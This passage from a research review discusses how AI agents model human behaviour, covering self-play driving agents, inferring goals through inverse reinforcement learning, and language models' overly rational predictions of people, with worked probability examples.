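| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | None | Rule-based cars, some following recorded human paths; copies |
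| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | 30 minutes | Recorded cars that don't react; copies |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 10 minutes to 30 hours | Recorded road users that don't react; rule-based cars; copies |

None of them put the agent on a road with a person who could respond to it. Both sides say real driving remains untested.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow on a smaller scale, training agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. The agents did far worse than Gigaflow's on the standard tests, but their networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less training.

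In 63 test scenes, two copies approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it should give way. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line where the side-road car should yield changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and could hit it if it pulled out.

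Sisask and colleagues suggest more detailed rewards, larger models and human data. They haven't found a general method for defining a reward for giving way correctly, so this behavior is a good candidate for learning from people.

### What human data costs

The amount of human data an agent needs depends on what it has to learn from people. Driving agents improved with 30 minutes of recordings, while the successful Hanabi agents used more than 100,000 games. Hanabi agents have to learn from people what hints mean, but driving agents can learn to steer and avoid obstacles in simulation. The driving agents also used more human data than those 30 minutes, because their self-play scenes took roads, starting positions and destinations from a much larger collection of real traffic.

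An anchor also reflects the people whose games were recorded. Hu and colleagues suspect that their agents fell short with experts partly because few experts play on BoardGameArena. Dizdarević and colleagues have the opposite problem, because the two-player games they released average 23.4 points and all their data comes from players who follow one community's conventions. An agent's results with their proxies may therefore be little evidence of how it would do with beginners.

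Conventions also change over time and differ between places. Jacob and colleagues' Go model learned from professional games played between 1900 and 2014, before players could study with superhuman programs. A driving agent anchored to recordings from one city may have the wrong habits for another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tries to avoid collecting new recordings by continuing self-play on a map of the new city. But the map doesn't show how local drivers behave when two of them want the same gap.

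Designers can lower $\lambda$ to let an agent depart from old habits, but the agent will then also follow useful habits less closely. In piKL's formula, an action with an anchor probability of zero stays at zero however valuable it is. Neural networks rarely assign exactly zero, but they could assign a probability close to zero to a convention that people adopted after the recordings ended.

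## What follows for agents that infer people's goals or predict their behaviour?

An agent that infers people's goals by asking what it would have wanted in their place will mistake some of their errors for preferences. In most of the games discussed so far, everyone knew the goal, and a wrong model of the other player led only to bad predictions. When the agent also has to infer the goal, the same wrong model can lead it to help with something the person never wanted.

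### The long way to work

Suppose a program watches someone walk from the station to their office. The direct route takes 10 minutes and the river route takes 15. The program starts with an 80% probability that the person wants to arrive quickly and a 20% probability that they want to walk by the river. It knows both routes and plans well. In the person's place, it would take the river route 90% of the time if it wanted to walk by the river and 5% of the time if it wanted to arrive quickly.

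The person takes the river route. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they want the river is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.82.$$

But the person has just moved to the city and doesn't know that the direct route exists.

Another program allows for this by assuming that half of newcomers don't know the direct route and so always walk along the river, whatever they want. The probability of one river walk is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$ if the person wants the river and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$ if they want to arrive quickly.

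| River walks in a row | Probability of wanting the river, if the program assumes the person knows both routes | The same, if it allows for ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 31% |
| 2 | 99% | 31% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 25% |

Watching for longer makes the program with the wrong model more certain of its mistake, and it will keep suggesting other scenic walks. Only the program that allows for ignorance has a reason to mention the direct route. If it does so after two days and the person switches to that route the next morning, the probability that they want the river falls to about 5%.

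### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

The better program needed an assumption about how many newcomers know the direct route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a program cannot learn this kind of assumption only by watching people, however long it watches.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards behind observed behaviour. One model describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The agent sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

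Several explanations therefore fit the river walks equally well:

| What the person wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| To walk by the river | Well |
| To arrive quickly | Well, but without knowing the direct route |
| To avoid the river | As badly as possible, always choosing what they like least |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. Asking the person doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour. The agent has to assume that people usually know what they want and say it honestly.

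Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, probably won't pick out the sensible one here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since a planner and a reward function together produce the policy, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Adding very little to that description, such as "the person gets a point for doing whatever they do", turns it into a silly explanation. Silly explanations are therefore among the simplest, and the sensible one is probably longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing, so "wants the river and plans well" is about as simple as "hates the river and plans terribly". This argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

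People can infer each other's goals because they share assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. If a newcomer takes the river path because they have never seen the direct route, most of us would agree that this doesn't show a preference for rivers. An agent that uses its own planning as the planner $p$ also makes such an assumption. This lets it narrow down the person's goal, but it infers the wrong one when the person plans differently.

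### Can an agent learn what mistakes people make?

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that the person plans fairly well or that the agent knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid where seven squares gave or took away points. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to smaller rewards along the way, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. They scored each inferred goal by the share of the available points an agent would earn by pursuing it.

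| Simulated person | Agent assumes perfect planning | Agent assumes noisy planning | Agent learns the planner from tasks with known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Noisy and easily tempted | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Learning the planner did best on average. When Shah and colleagues dropped both the known goals and the starting assumption that people plan well, the score fell to 2.6%, as you'd expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

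The learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning. An agent watching the perfect planner scored 98.1% with an exact calculation, about 11 points more than with the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too strong, since the average benefit over assuming noisy planning was about 10 points.

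Assuming perfect planning worked surprisingly well for simulated people who were biased but not noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because the simulated people still reached the best square eventually, which revealed their goal. The destination of the newcomer by the river gives no such clue, because both routes end at the office. The experiment included no real people, so it can't show how well the assumptions fit real people.

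People tend to repeat their mistakes. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy planning, assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward, but treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, someone walks to work by the same inferior route four days in a row. If the model is given their goal of reaching the office, it still predicts that they will take the best route on the fifth day.

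Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to whole policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect and $\beta$ sets how strongly people favour good policies. A person now has a stable habit, which is probably a fairly good one, and the agent can learn it by watching. In three Overcooked kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning without training on any human recordings, by updating its predictions during a game of less than three minutes.

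This model assumes that people plan fairly well and that the agent knows their goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve goal inference too, but they didn't test that. They point out that a model that can't explain people's behaviour even when given their goal is unlikely to infer the goal from the behaviour.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which the error in the reward stays below a given limit. It also shows that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward.

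A small calculation gives a feel for this. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward between two options is

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

In a logit choice model, someone who chooses A over B 99.9% of the time values A about 6.9 more than B. If they also press the wrong button once in a hundred choices, they will choose A about 98.9% of the time. An agent that doesn't allow for these slips will infer a difference of only 4.5, underestimating the preference by about a third.

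Skalse and Abate's result describes the worst-case errors, not the typical ones. Some kinds of error are harmless, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies which ones each common model of behaviour can tolerate. It also mentions research by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on agents that are wrong about which options a person had, the mistake in the river example.

Human errors can even help an agent infer what people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. But the agent needs a model of optimism, because if it assumes that the person judged the risk accurately, it will overestimate how much they want the reward.

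### What do language models expect people to choose?

Researchers can ask a language model to predict people's behaviour without giving it special training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. A typical problem might offer 40 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 100 dollars. The gamble is worth 50 dollars on average, but many people would take the 40.

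The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with people's choices and with the rule of always taking the option worth more on average. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
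| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

Reasoning moved the models' predictions somewhat closer to people's choices, but much closer to the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

The models were also tested on inferring preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that assumes rational choice, so people also seem to expect others to be rational.

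Language models can also infer preferences from behaviour that reveals none, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026). Taking 2 dollars over 1 yen, for example, doesn't show that someone prefers dollars as a currency, because 2 dollars is worth more.

### Guessing what a room full of students will guess

Predicting people matters more when they are also predicting you. In the guess-the-number game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone were perfectly rational and expected the same of others, they would all pick 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so 0 usually loses.

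In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models from 2024 play 16 versions of this game, 50 times each. They described to the models the opponents from earlier experiments with people, then compared the models' numbers with those people's averages. Four of the five models usually picked lower numbers than people had. HSE University's article on the published version of the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, says that models often lose by playing "too smart". The published version used newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

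But picking a lower number than the average person isn't a mistake in this game. If people average 36.7 and the fraction is two thirds, the number to aim for is about 24.5. The table works this out for four versions with 18 players, ignoring the model's own effect on the average, which would lower the number to aim for by less than half a point:

| Opponents | Fraction | People's average | Number to aim for | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
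|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

All three models guessed too low against the game theorists, which fits the idea that the models overestimated these opponents. Against students, GPT-4o and Claude sometimes guessed too low and sometimes too high, but they were nearly always closer to the target than the average person was. The models also played imperfectly in the two-player versions. Guessing 0 can never lose in those games, because the lower number is always closer to the target, but the models' guesses averaged between 10 and 46.

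The results are also hard to interpret because the instructions told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which gave it good grounds to use its own reasoning as a model of theirs.

### Simulated customers and simulated students

Naous and colleagues found that chat assistants are bad at playing users, so tests that rely on them can mislead developers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 real people. The models and people all played customers dealing with the same AI agent, across 165 airline and shopping tasks.

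Zhou and colleagues scored similarity out of 100 using six measures, including how customers wrote, when they gave information, how they reacted to errors and how they rated the service. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative and gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to object. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

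More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Training a model to imitate people didn't guarantee a good simulator either. Four small models trained for this purpose scored between 47 and 67, while an ordinary model of similar size scored 69.5. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also found that Centaur, a family of models trained on data from psychology experiments, performed near chance in a new task and didn't use the strategy people used.

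Simulated customers can make an agent look either better or worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a simulator that works for one group may be misleading for another.

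Exams give a cleaner test of whether a model can predict the mistakes of people who know less. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models to rate how hard students would find questions from medical, English and college admission exams. On average, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. Advanced models generally rated the questions as easier than students found them.

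Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would. This usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on the maths questions. Similarly, weakening a chess engine doesn't make it play like a weak human player.

### Is this the same failure as in self-play?

Cooking agents trained by self-play move too efficiently to predict people well, and language models that reason step by step make what looks like a similar error by predicting choices that are too rational. The language models' own choices are often similarly rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains when they have no other instructions, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found that their choices between gambles were close to rational. A model that used its own choices to predict people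 would make roughly the errors that Liu and colleagues found.

Unlike a self-play agent, a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is a form of behaviour cloning. Later training for correct and helpful answers may make it behave less like ordinary people, much as self-play did to agents that started from human games. The result depends on the task, though. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

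Some of the evidence also counts against the idea that models simply project their own behaviour onto people. If they did, they should rate the questions they get wrong as harder than the ones they get right. Li and colleagues found that models gave a higher difficulty rating to a question they had failed than to one they had answered correctly 56% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%. This test isn't conclusive, because the models had the correct answers while rating the questions, which may have made hard questions seem easier.

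In the guess-the-number game, models also adjusted to their opponents. With a fraction of one half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 3 on average against people who did well on a test of careful reasoning and 27 against people who did badly. A program with one fixed policy for everybody wouldn't change its guesses like this, although much of the change may come from the instruction to share the opponents' abilities.

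*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' predictions of their own behaviour fitted other models' behaviour about as well as their own. So the models seem to have little special knowledge of what they themselves would do. They can still project their choices onto people, because a model can work through a gamble and give its answer as its prediction of a person without knowing anything about itself.

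The models may instead have learned this error from people. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be less drawn to risk, or less averse to it, than they were themselves. They expected others to be more rational than themselves rather than projecting their own choices, and a model that learns from human writing could pick up the same expectation.

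The experiments with games are therefore a good reason to test language models against real people, but they don't show why the models' predictions go wrong, and the right fix depends on the cause. If a model projects its own reasoning onto people, it may help to have it consider how a less careful person would think. If it has learned a mistaken view of people from their writing, it needs records of what people actually do.

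### When is your own choice evidence about other people?

Projection is sometimes justified. People tend to give a higher estimate of how common a choice is if they made it themselves. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that some of this projection is statistically sound, because your own choice is a sample of one from the population.

Suppose you have no idea what share $\theta$ of people would choose as you did, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After taking your own choice into account, your estimate should be

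$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta \, d\theta} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Someone who chose the other option should instead expect two thirds of people to agree with them, so your estimates differ even though neither of you has made a mistake.

Your own choice counts for less as you see more of other people's. If you have watched $n$ others and $k$ of them chose as you did, the estimate becomes

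$$\frac{k+2}{n+3}.$$

Suppose 5 out of 20 other people made the same choice as you. Starting from a uniform prior, you would estimate that 27% of people would make that choice, or 30% if you also counted yourself. Projection goes wrong when you give your own choice much more weight than anyone else's.

The argument also requires you to be a typical member of the population, and an AI agent isn't one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent's choice is as informative as a random person's, and that it is otherwise uninformative. The agent's estimate should then be $0.1 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 52\%$, barely above 50%.

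How well an agent's own choice predicts a person's depends on how the agent came to make it. A cook trained by self-play goes round the ring in a direction set by chance during training, so its choice is no evidence of which way a person will go. A chess engine's choice to recapture a piece is better evidence, because almost any player can see the reasons for it. In matters of taste, a language model's choice may be even better evidence, because the model learned from what people wrote.

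Asking the same model a thousand times doesn't give you a sample of a thousand people. Even asking different models may add little, because Li and colleagues found that the models' difficulty ratings matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results. A few dozen observations of real people in the same situation should therefore usually outweigh anything an agent can learn from its own choices.
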